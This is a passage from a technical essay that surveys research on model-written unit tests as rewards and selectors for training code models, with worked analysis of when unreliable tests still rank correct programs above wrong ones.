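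In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic that tests are easy to write. They expect writing a test to take about as much reasoning as writing the program, because a model must understand the rule the program would implement to predict its output. They also found that inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases, whose correct outputs are harder to work out. When they rewarded a test writer separately for inputs that could expose the bug and for correct outputs, 62.6% of its inputs could expose the bug but only 44.7% of its outputs were right. When they rewarded only correct tests that exposed the bug, 67.7% of the outputs were right but only 47.5% of the inputs could expose it. Under both schemes, about 30% of tests got both the input and the output right.

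The scores in Wang and colleagues' paper allow a direct comparison, since the same model wrote both programs and tests. These are the percentages that were correct for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before and after they trained it to do both jobs. (LiveBench is a general benchmark with a coding part, and CodeContests and CodeForces contain contest problems.)

| | Tests, before | Programs, before | Tests, after | Programs, after |
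|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 | 36.4 | 73.3 | 47.5 |
| MBPP | 72.8 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 | 33.5 | 81.4 | 40.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 | 25.6 | 86.0 | 32.1 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 | 7.3 | 82.3 | 12.1 |

Before training, the model was at most a few points better at writing tests than programs on the first three benchmarks. After training, it was much better at tests on all five. On CodeForces, 82% of its tests were correct, although it solved only 12% of the problems. So a model can learn to write correct tests for problems it usually fails. But the test scores count every correct test, including those that any carelessly written program would pass, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that tests that are both correct and able to expose bugs are harder to get.

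### How unreliable tests can rank programs

Researchers first used model-written tests to choose among finished programs. In CodeT, a method from 2022, a model writes several programs and several tests for the same problem. CodeT runs the programs on the tests and uses the results to choose which program to submit. It does not train the model.

Wang and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, called best-of-N, which submits the program that passes the most tests. Their theorem gives a condition under which this ranking is reliable even though some of the tests are wrong. It compares one correct program with one wrong program and uses three probabilities:

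- p_u is the probability that a test from the supervisor has the correct expected output.
- p_01 is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

In the subscripts, the first digit is for the program and the second is for the test, with 0 meaning wrong and 1 meaning correct. The theorem assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and never passes a wrong one. If each input has exactly one right answer, this follows from what "correct" means. This assumption can fail when a task allows several answers or when the test's input breaks the rules of the problem. The theorem also assumes that the verdicts on different tests are independent, which fails when the tests share the same misunderstanding.

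Now run both programs on one test. The correct program gains a point on the wrong one if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which happens with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise both pass or both fail, and the test makes no difference. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

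$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}$$

If 60% of the tests are correct, and the wrong program passes 30% of the correct tests and 20% of the wrong ones, then μ = 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.34. On average, the correct program passes 60% of all tests and the wrong program passes 26%.

After m tests, the expected lead is mμ, while the random variation in the lead grows only with the square root of m. If μ is positive, adding tests therefore brings the probability that the correct program is ahead as close to 1 as we like. If μ is negative, adding tests makes it more and more likely that the wrong program is ahead. With the numbers above, the correct program is ahead 42% of the time after one test, 81% after five and about 97.5% after sixteen. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

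$$P(\text{correct program ahead}) \ge 1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

The bound is very cautious. For sixteen tests it guarantees only 21%.

With the same p_01 and p_00, μ stays positive even if most of the tests are wrong, as long as more than 22% are correct. Most wrong tests have little effect on the ranking because both programs fail them. A wrong test favours the wrong program only if that program's output happens to match the test's wrong answer.

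This coincidence is much more likely when the answer is yes or no, a case that Wang and colleagues mention as a problem. Suppose a wrong program gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of inputs, and the test writer's mistakes are independent of the program's. The program passes a correct test with probability 1 − e. It passes a wrong test with probability e, because there is only one wrong answer and the program matches it whenever it is wrong. Substituting these values gives μ = e(2p_u − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the tests are correct.

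The result also depends on basing the reward on the number of tests a program passes. If the reward required a program to pass all sixteen tests, and 60% of the tests were correct on average, a correct program would receive it about 0.03% of the time. When the reward is based on the count, GRPO gives a correct program a positive advantage whenever its score is above the group's average, even if it fails some tests.

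p_01 and p_00 vary from bug to bug, as a filter's false-positive rate does. If the supervisor never writes a test in which the largest number repeats, p_01 is 1 for `sorted(xs)[-2]`. Then μ cannot be positive for that bug, even if its average across bugs is high, and writing more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

### Training the test writer

Wang and colleagues use μ as a training target as well. In their method, CURE, one model learns to write both programs and tests:

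1. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests.
2. A computer runs every program on every model-written test and on the trusted tests that come with the problem.
3. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes.
4. Each model-written test gets a reward based on which programs pass it. A program counts as correct for this purpose if it passes all the trusted tests.
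5. The training algorithm makes the programs and tests with above-average rewards more likely.

In the rule Wang and colleagues describe, a test that all the correct programs pass earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that at least one correct program fails loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. Their printed formula multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, presumably by mistake, because that formula can never give a positive reward.

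Suppose four of the 16 programs for the second-largest-number task are correct, nine are `sorted(xs)[-2]` and three return the largest number. The last column shows a simpler reward, which is 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | CURE reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 | +12 | 1 |
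| [1, 8, 4] → 4 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 12 | +3 | 1 |
| [1, 8, 4] → 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 | −12 | 0 |

The simpler reward would push the test writer toward trivial tests, because [1, 8, 4] earns the same reward as [5, 5, 3] with less risk of getting the output wrong. Under the CURE reward, a test that every program passes earns nothing, so the test writer earns a reward only by finding inputs on which wrong programs fail. The CURE reward also distinguishes between the two wrong tests. The one that no program passes gets no penalty because it doesn't affect the ranking, while the one that shares the programs' mistake gets the lowest reward in the table.

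Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With the CURE reward, these figures fell to 36.5% and 9.1%. If 60% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would rise from 0.29 to 0.34, a useful improvement. But wrong programs still passed more than a third of the correct tests.

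### A 4B test writer and a 14B student

In the experiment most relevant to the second view, Wang and colleagues first trained a small test writer, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. They started from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, and applied CURE for 50 steps. The share of its tests that were correct rose from 36.8% to 84.6% on LiveBench and from 50.9% to 86.8% on LiveCodeBench. It rose by 7 to 29 points on the other three benchmarks.

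They then used this model's tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. In a second run, the same student trained with trusted tests as the reward. Both runs lasted 150 steps. The researchers measured how much each run improved the student's programs, its own tests, and its best-of-N score with 16 programs and 16 tests. They report that the 4B model's tests gave improvements comparable to those from trusted tests on all three measures. They show the results only in a chart without printed values, so it's hard to tell how close the improvements were.

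The student's own tests improved, which suggests that it practised writing both programs and tests during these runs. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that training a model only to write programs did not make its tests more accurate.

This result is encouraging for anyone who lacks trusted tests for a set of problems, but two features of the test writer limit what we can conclude from it about weak supervision.

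The 4B model's CURE training relied on trusted tests to determine which programs were correct, and so which of the model's own tests earned a reward. CURE does not need the reference programs that earlier methods of training test writers used. The abstract of the conference version, *CURE*, says that the model can supply rewards "even in the absence of any labeled supervision". That is accurate for the student's training but not for the whole process. The paper also describes only one training set, of about 4,500 CodeContests problems. If the student trained on the same problems, its test writer had already been trained on them with trusted tests. A test writer might do worse on problems that nobody had written tests for.

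Also, the 4B model is smaller than the student but much better at programming. The paper's tables give these percentages of correct programs:

| | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 53.0 | 28.8 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B (test writer) | 74.6 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (student before training) | 36.4 | 76.3 | 33.5 | 25.6 | 7.3 |
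| The same 14B model after 350 steps of CURE | 47.5 | 78.5 | 40.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 |

The test writer has fewer parameters than the student it supervises, but it is the stronger programmer. It solves about twice as many problems as the student on LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, and four times as many on CodeForces. It was already far ahead before CURE because it belongs to a newer generation of models and reasons at length. The 14B model did not catch up even after 350 steps of CURE with trusted tests.

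The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model's tests can be used to train a model that is already better at programming. It also lacks some comparisons that would show where the improvement came from, such as training with tests from the original Qwen3-4B, to show how much the test writer's training mattered, or with tests from the student itself. Training the student to imitate the 4B model's programs might also have worked just as well, since the 4B model was the better programmer.

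Writing tests with a small reasoning model also takes a lot of compute. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B writes an average of 3,899 tokens for each CodeContests test, even after Wang and colleagues adjusted its reward to favour shorter reasoning. By the usual estimate of compute per token, that is equivalent to about 1,100 tokens from the 14B student. Sixteen tests for one problem would be equivalent to about 18,000. The same tests can check every program the student writes for that problem, so the compute spent on them matters less as training goes on.

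One of the printed examples shows how the model uses all those tokens. The task was to choose up to two courses that don't overlap and give the highest total happiness. The model made up three courses worth 5, 6 and 4, and first calculated the best total as 10, treating the first two as overlapping. Its check found that they took place in different periods, so the right answer was 11 and a test expecting 10 would have been wrong. It then lengthened the first course so that the two did overlap, which made 10 correct.

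### Small test writers and stronger programmers

Wang and colleagues also used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests to choose among programs by two OpenAI models, each of which wrote 16 programs per problem. With these tests, GPT-4o-mini scored on average 5.5 points higher than with its own, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.8 points higher. But this is not a clear case of weak supervision, because the 4B model solves more problems than either of them on all five benchmarks when each gets one attempt. GPT-4.1-mini comes closest, with 65.4% on LiveBench and 51.3% on CodeContests. Its smaller gain could mean that the 4B model's tests help less as the programmer improves, or that its own tests were better to begin with.

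*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) looks more closely at the effect of adding tests. In its opening experiment, one model wrote 200 programs for each problem in an enlarged version of HumanEval, and another wrote 100 unit tests, each made up of several cases. The paper then checked the program that passed the most tests against the benchmark's own tests. More tests gave better results across different pairings of program-writing and test-writing models, which agrees with the theorem for positive μ. The paper also trained an 8B test writer, CodeRM, on tests checked against reference solutions and used it to choose among programs from larger models, but did not train a program-writing model on the test results.

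Using tests to choose among finished programs is also less demanding than using them as a reward. When choosing, a bug that the tests miss matters only if one of the programs happens to contain it. During reinforcement learning, the student learns to write more of whatever passes, so a missed bug can become more common.

Li and colleagues used model-written tests for training. Their method, ATGEN, uses GRPO to train a model to write tests that expose the fault in a given program. The model receives the problem and the faulty program, and gets separate rewards for a correct expected output, a correct test that the program fails, and the required format. A reference solution determines whether the expected output is correct.

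The faulty programs get harder to catch during training. In the version that worked best for the 7B test writer, GPT-4o-mini writes new attempts at a problem once the test writer can catch the current fault. An attempt that passes the latest model-written test but fails the human-written ones becomes the next faulty program. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs raised the rate at which the 7B model produced a correct, fault-exposing test from 14.4% to 34.0%, and using the harder programs raised it to 37.0%.

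They compared it with UTGen, an earlier test writer that learned by imitating a fixed collection of tests. The evaluation used 911 faulty programs.

| Test writer | Correct tests (%) | Correct tests that expose the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| UTGen (7B) | 31.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2 | 23.4 |
| ATGEN (7B) | 74.4 | 37.0 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of correct tests that expose the fault. It is about 50% for ATGEN, 51% for UTGen and 54% for the untrained model. ATGEN's correct tests are no more likely to expose the fault than the others', so its advantage comes almost entirely from getting more outputs right.

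The last column is also the first term of μ, p_u(1 − p_01). For ATGEN, this term is 0.37 and 25.6% of the tests are wrong, so μ would average 0.11 even if every faulty program passed every wrong test. For UTGen, 68% of the tests are wrong, so the average μ turns negative once faulty programs pass more than about 24% of those wrong tests. These are averages over many faults, and μ could still be negative for the hardest ones. On the hardest third of the programs, ATGEN produced a correct, fault-exposing test only 21% of the time.

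Li and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to program, each with rewards from a different one of the three 7B test writers. The student trained on ATGEN's tests clearly outperformed the other two on both APPS and Codeforces problems. So a better test writer provides better rewards, as μ would suggest. The researchers didn't train a student on trusted tests, so we can't tell how much ATGEN's student lost by not having them.

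Wrong tests can also make the training reward hard to interpret. With tests from the untrained 7B model, the student's total reward, an average of two formatting scores and the share of tests passed, soon levelled off at about 0.7. If only 27% of the tests were correct, as in the evaluation above, even a perfect program with full marks for formatting would average about 0.76. A student near that limit could barely raise its reward further, even if it still wrote many wrong programs.

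Li and colleagues used tests from ATGEN, UTGen and human writers to choose among programs for APPS problems. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct for 35.0% of problems with ATGEN's tests, 30.7% with UTGen's and 38.3% with the human-written tests. Using more than ten tests did not improve ATGEN's result. Li and colleagues explain that ATGEN's training rewards a single revealing test, so further tests for the same program add little. According to the theorem, the ranking would keep improving toward a perfect one if the tests were independent and μ were positive for every wrong program, so at least one of those conditions evidently fails here.

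The experiments differ in who wrote the programs and in how much trusted data went into the test writer:

| Experiment | Test writer | Program writer | Use of the tests | Trusted data used to train the test writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Reward for training | Trusted tests |
| Wang and colleagues | ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Choosing programs | Trusted tests |
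| *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* | CodeRM (8B) | Larger models | Choosing programs | Reference solutions |
| Li and colleagues | ATGEN (7B) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reward for training | Reference solutions and human-written tests |
| Li and colleagues | UTGen (7B) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reward for training | Reference solutions |

In both experiments that trained a student, the supervisor had an advantage over it. The 4B model was better at programming than its student, and the 7B test writers were more than twice their student's size and came from the same model family.

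The best evidence that a weaker model can test a stronger model's programs comes from Li and colleagues' evaluation of fault finding, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty programs. A 3B version of ATGEN wrote a correct test that exposed the fault 32.4% of the time, up from 6.6% before training. GPT-4o-mini did so 17.2% of the time, and GPT-4-turbo 23.4%. The 3B model is very probably a worse programmer than GPT-4o-mini, because in Wang and colleagues' tables GPT-4o-mini beats even the 7B model from the 3B model's family on all five benchmarks, for example by 44.3% to 26.9% on LiveCodeBench.

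After training with reference solutions, a small model can find faults in a stronger code model's programs, and can find them more often than the stronger model does. Its tests might therefore be a useful reward for training the stronger model. Checking this would require training a model like GPT-4o-mini with the 3B model's tests as the reward and comparing it with a copy trained on trusted tests.

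## Third view: tests repeat their author's mistakes

Li and colleagues could train a small model to find faults because they checked its expected outputs against reference solutions. Without a reference, a weak model has to work out the expected outputs itself, based on the same interpretation of the task as its programs. According to the third view, its tests are therefore wrong on the same inputs as its programs, where good tests matter most.

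### One misreading, two mistakes

Suppose the supervisor is asked for the second-largest distinct number in a list but writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which returns the second-to-last item of the sorted list. If it works out the expected outputs for its tests by the same rule, the buggy program passes them all. A correct program passes only the tests in which the list's largest number occurs once.

In the margin formula from the last section, p_01 and p_00 are then both 1, so μ = −(1 − p_u). On average, the correct program trails by 1 − p_u points per test, where 1 − p_u is the share of tests in which the largest number repeats. The two programs tie if the author never thinks of repeated numbers, but the wrong program leads by half a point per test if the author carefully puts a repeated maximum in half of the tests. Asking for more unusual inputs, which is normally good advice, therefore makes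 this suite worse.

A milder case has the same problem. Suppose 40% of the tests are correct, and the wrong program passes half of the correct tests and 90% of the wrong ones. With p_u = 0.4, p_01 = 0.5 and p_00 = 0.9,

$$\mu = 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = -0.34$$

The correct program passes 40% of the tests on average and the wrong one passes 74%. The wrong program is ahead 54% of the time after one test, 76% after five and about 94% after sixteen, so extra tests make the wrong choice more likely. With these values of p_u and p_01, μ is negative when the wrong program passes more than a third of the wrong tests.

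A p_u of 0.4 is realistic for contest problems, where fewer than half of the tests written by Wang and colleagues' untrained 14B model were correct. But a p_00 of 0.9 is far above the 0.091 and 0.147 they measured when trained versions of that model wrote both the programs and the tests. Most wrong tests must therefore have contained a different mistake from the program's.

An average of 14.7% can still hide a few bad cases. One bug in eight could match 90% of the wrong tests, for example, while the other seven each match 4%. These measurements are therefore evidence against the claim that a model's wrong tests usually match its bugs, but they don't rule out a minority of bugs that the wrong tests nearly always match.

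### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One proposal for critical systems was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

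Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

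If failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together about once in a million. There are 351 pairs among 27 versions, so some coincidences were expected. But 1,255 inputs each caused at least two versions to fail, and two of those inputs each caused eight to fail. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their programmers worked separately. When one model writes both a program and its tests, the two are less independent, so their failures should overlap at least as much. But for p_00 to be high, the program and the test must also give the same wrong answer when they fail on the same input. That is likely if both errors come from the same misreading, and less likely if the input was merely difficult.

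### What model-written tests miss

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 recent contest problems, each with about 37 wrong programs people had submitted. They asked three large open models to write 50 complete tests per problem. Few of the tests were valid. Each problem's test suite often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and the suites caught all of them on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own programs passed these tests easily, and on AtCoder problems with official tests, they did substantially better on the model-written tests than on the official ones.

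The tests also overlapped. Ma and colleagues listed which wrong programs each test caught and counted the distinct lists. With TestChain, an existing method in which the model writes both inputs and outputs, 50 tests gave only about 25 distinct lists. The rest caught nothing or caught exactly the same programs as another test.

Overlap limits what further tests can add. Let p be the average chance that a test exposes a wrong program, and let ρ be the average correlation between the tests' results. Ma and colleagues estimate that n tests are worth only

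$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so that the share of wrong programs caught levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, ten tests catch about 72% of wrong programs, fifty catch 81%, and no number catches more than about 83%. Ten independent tests would catch 97%.

The ceiling is approximate and applies to a mix of bugs. A thousand random lists would almost certainly expose the repeated-maximum bug, but random inputs almost never trigger some other bugs. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 100 tests with random inputs and correct outputs reached a detection rate of only 82.85%.

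Ma and colleagues also found that suites built mainly from model-written material missed many more human bugs than model bugs. This fits the third view poorly, since we would expect the opposite if tests always missed their author's own kind of mistake. They attribute the result to models making similar mistakes, which model-written tests concentrate on. That would be a weakness in a general benchmark but less of one in training, where the student is also a model.

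The miss rate for model bugs may be too low, though, because a buggy program can be counted as correct if no available test exposes the bug. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. Of these programs, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed LeetCode's tests. LiveCodeBench takes its expected outputs from trusted solutions, so its tests missed these bugs because their inputs didn't trigger them.

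### When the test writer sees the code

Test writers often see the program they are testing. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two uses of that program. It can help the writer call the right functions, or it can supply the expected outputs. When it supplies the expected outputs, the test counts whatever the program does as correct, even if the test writer understood the task perfectly.

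The dependence can be indirect. If one model describes a faulty program in words and another writes tests from the description alone, those tests may still expect the faulty behaviour. Liang and colleagues base this claim on reasoning about where expected behaviour comes from, not on a measured error rate. Their argument doesn't rule out showing test writers faulty code. ATGEN's test writer also saw faulty programs, but its task was to break them.

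Tests can be incomplete even when they pass a trusted check. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects and to write tests that reproduce them. They rewarded the model for each test that failed on the original code and passed once they applied the known fix. A test can meet both conditions and still accept a partial fix.

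They print two tests that earned the reward despite gaps. The first was for Django, a framework for building websites, which needed a filter to escape special characters such as `<` in every item of a list. The filter should leave alone any strings already marked as safe, and the project's own tests check this. The model's test did not, so a patch that escaped those strings again could pass. The second was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The project's tests check the general rule that a tensor product raised to a power x becomes a tensor product of powers. The model's test checked only particular products and substitutions, so a patch that handled just those could pass.

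These tests are incomplete, but their expected outputs are right, so they support a weaker claim than the one about shared misreadings. Yang and colleagues say such cases are occasional. They also trained the bug fixer on the projects' own tests, so these gaps could not have taught it wrong fixes.

The model's tests were later used to choose among its patches. Its success rate on 500 real bug reports rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with forty of each. Three patches and three tests beat a majority vote among forty patches, which would have been unlikely if the tests had mostly repeated the patches' mistakes. But choosing with the projects' own tests would still have given better results.

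### Asking the model only for inputs

If a wrong expected output is the main danger, one reply is to take the outputs from somewhere else. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, did this to strengthen the tests for a large collection of contest problems. Their purpose was to train models to write faster programs, but first they needed tests that rejected wrong ones. Their procedure was:

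1. A 32B model reads the problem and one verified human program, and writes a small program that generates random inputs.
2. That generator produces 15 inputs, including edge cases and small cases.
3. A computer runs up to ten verified human programs on them.
4. If at least two of those programs agree on all 15 outputs, the inputs and outputs become tests.

The researchers repeated this with ten generators per problem. The supervisor's misreading can no longer affect the expected outputs, because human programs compute them. If the supervisor suggests the input [5, 5, 3], those programs return 3. In the margin formula, p_u becomes 1 and μ becomes 1 − p_01, which is never negative. A wrong program can still tie with a correct one if the supervisor never suggests an input that exposes the error, but more tests cannot put the wrong program ahead.

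Chambon and colleagues examined 257 problems for which this produced new tests. On average, the share of known wrong programs that passed every test fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. It fell on 120 problems and stayed the same on the other 137. But the average pass rate of programs labelled correct fell too, from 99.99% to 89.98%, with drops on 134 problems. These figures describe the new tests before any cleaning.

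In the purity formula from the first view, the new tests lower a and raise b. If we take the averages at face value, filtering with the old tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 12, and filtering with the new ones multiplies them by about 43. However, the new tests also reject one correct program in ten.

Not all of those programs were really correct. Chambon and colleagues looked at individual problems and found several causes:

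| What the new tests did | Wrong programs that passed | "Correct" programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered an edge case the old tests missed | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% |
| Exposed real bugs in programs labelled correct | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% |
| Used inputs too slow for many correct programs | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% |
| Broke the problem's own rules | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% |

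The first two are improvements and the last two are faults in the tests, but all four lower the pass rate of "correct" programs. Some problems also allow several right answers, so a fixed expected output rejects valid programs. The researchers therefore removed tests that too many verified programs failed. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests rejected more than a quarter of its correct programs or passed more than 5% of the wrong ones. Cleaning reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. Too strict a rule could leave mostly easy problems, because better tests reject the most programs on hard problems.

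It is less clear that the stronger tests improved the student model. Adding them to the reward raised a 7B student's score from 43.5% to 46.7%, but that score counted only programs that passed tests generated in the same way. On LiveCodeBench, which has separate tests, the student's score fell from 44.2% to 42.6%, which could be due to chance.

Input-only generation still depends on the model producing inputs that expose bugs. To help with this, Ma and colleagues developed SAGA, a method that gives a model correct human programs and wrong submissions paired with their later corrections. The model wrote code to generate inputs that target the differences between the wrong and corrected programs, and a trusted solution supplied the outputs. On 270 recent problems with 50 tests each, random inputs caught 81.07% of wrong programs and SAGA's inputs caught 90.62%. The share of problems on which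 the tests caught every wrong program rose from 16.72% to 32.58%.

With a 7B model in place of the much larger DeepSeek-V3, SAGA caught 79.78% of wrong programs, and caught all of them on 22.96% of problems. Another 7B model, trained on SAGA's output for 15,000 problems, reached 89.44% and 29.11% respectively. So small models miss wrong programs at least partly because they lack examples, which training can supply.

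### Sound tests first, then adversarial ones

Researchers can instead use a trusted program to train a model to predict outputs itself. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single model that writes both programs and tests. Its method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), has two stages. In stage 1, a test earns a reward if the reference program produces the test's expected output, unless the test is copied from an example in the problem. This teaches the model to get outputs right, but it also rewards trivial tests.

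Stage 2 begins once about 75% of the tests are right. The model is now given one of its own wrong programs from the latest training steps, and a test earns a reward only if the reference program passes it and the wrong program fails it. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes. A small model trained with the stage 2 reward from the start earned almost nothing for a long time, because it rarely got both the output and the input right.

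They also prove a version of the ranking theorem for this setting. Let α be the share of tests that are wrong, and let δ be the chance that a test is correct and catches the wrong program. The correct program wins in the long run if δ > α. In the notation of the last section, δ − α is p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u), which is μ with p_00 set to 1.

This is the third view's worst case, in which the wrong program passes every wrong test. If half of a test writer's correct tests catch the bug, the condition requires more than two thirds of all its tests to be correct. Stage 1 lowers α and stage 2 raises δ.

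The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one program, and with the best of several programs, chosen using the model's own tests. TACO had 16 programs per problem and LiveCodeBench had 32.

| Model | TACO, one program | TACO, chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, chosen by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before TCS | 5.63 | 5.78 | 14.38 | 22.00 |
| 1.5B, after TCS | 12.31 | 20.52 | 20.63 | 27.47 |
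| 7B, before TCS | 14.36 | 18.67 | 28.56 | 43.01 |
| 7B, after TCS | 24.09 | 35.35 | 37.03 | 48.79 |

Before training, the 1.5B model's tests were almost useless for selecting programs on TACO. Better programs were available, because a separate model that scored the same programs without running them raised the result to 12.70%. If μ had been strongly negative for most problems, the untrained tests would have done worse than a random choice, but they did not. The result looks more like tests with unrelated errors than tests that systematically favour the wrong program. After training, the same model's tests added about eight points.

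Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the generated tests only to choose among finished programs. The dataset's own tests supplied every reward for writing programs. The experiment shows that training makes a model's tests better at judging programs, including programs the model wrote, but it doesn't show that such tests could replace trusted ones as the source of reward.

### Without a trusted program

Input-only generation and two-stage training both need a program known to be correct for each problem they use. This requirement is easy to meet for old contest problems, but hard for new software and even harder for tasks that no person can solve. Other remedies remain, but only some of them can correct a shared misreading.

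Trusted examples can help. Many task descriptions include a few inputs with their outputs, and these need no reference program. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using only these public tests to choose among the untrained 7B model's programs gave 45.99% on LiveCodeBench. Using the model's own tests gave 43.01%, and using both gave 46.15%. A handful of trusted examples therefore worked slightly better than 32 generated tests. However, they help with the repeated-maximum bug only if one of them contains a repeated maximum.

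A test writer can also learn on problems that have reference programs and then work on problems that don't. TCS needs no reference program after training, and its gains carried over to LiveCodeBench problems newer than its training data. This training should reduce wrong outputs on new problems, but without a reference program nobody can tell which outputs are still wrong.

Using a different model to write the tests should help when the two models make different mistakes. Tests from the trained 7B model improved the choice among stronger models' programs more than those models' own tests did. But the 7B model had also been trained specifically for testing, so having a different author may explain little of the gain. Knight and Leveson's result also suggests that the benefit of separate authors is limited, as does Ma and colleagues' finding that models make similar mistakes.

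Some checks can find bugs without an expected output. A crash is a fault whatever the right answer is. A test can also compare two runs of a program. For example, adding another copy of a number already in the list should not change the second-largest distinct number, but `sorted(xs)[-2]` returns 4 on [8, 4] and 8 on [8, 8, 4]. Someone still has to think of the rule, and a supervisor that misread the task would have no reason to propose it.

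Agreement among programs filters out random errors better than mistakes the programs share. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method that samples many programs, runs them on generated inputs and groups those that behave identically. It accepts an answer only if one group is large enough. Random errors nearly disappeared, because they rarely produce the same behaviour twice. In most of the errors that survived, the model had ignored a constraint or chosen the wrong algorithm. Many samples can share such a mistake, so the largest group can be wrong.

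The groups are still useful because they show where the programs disagree. For hard cases, the paper suggests writing clearer specifications or asking the user what they meant. In the second-largest-number task, the correct programs return 3 on [5, 5, 3] and those with the bug return 5, so a person could decide between them by answering one small question. If every program shared the bug, there would be no disagreement to ask about.

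## Fourth view: the gain comes from the stronger model itself

The fourth view is that most of the gain comes from the student. A large model learns a great deal about programming before anyone supervises it, but it doesn't reliably use what it has learned, and almost any training on the right kind of task might make it do so. Burns and colleagues explained their own results this way. A model that submits its own most common answer uses no supervisor. If a student can also improve by training on such answers, the weak model may have contributed less to the gains in the earlier experiments than it seemed.

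### Separating elicitation from teaching

Suppose a student scores 30% before training and 45% after training on a supervisor's tests. A second copy goes through the same training, but with verdicts that carry no information, and scores 42%. The supervisor's information then accounts for only three of the fifteen points. In general,

$$S_{\text{weak}} - S_{\text{start}} = (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{start}}) + (S_{\text{weak}} - S_{\text{control}})$$

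The first bracket is what training brings out without the supervisor, and the second is what the supervisor adds. PGR doesn't separate the two.

The right control depends on the claim. Training with random rewards keeps the problems, the student's own programs and the training algorithm, but removes all information about which programs are correct. Replacing the supervisor's tests with the student's own shows whether the supervisor's tests added any useful information that the student's lacked. Researchers can also leave the supervisor out, either by prompting the untrained student well or by training it on trusted tests alone, as Park and colleagues did for comparison with OPRD.

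Another approach is to ask what the student could do before training, given many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly in mathematics. Training made a correct answer more likely on a single attempt, but with many attempts the models solved a wider range of problems before training than after. A student that writes a correct program 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. If training raises the 5% to 40%, it has made an existing behaviour more common. This criterion becomes less meaningful as the number of attempts grows, since a model could eventually produce a correct short program by luck.

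### Rewards from a coin toss

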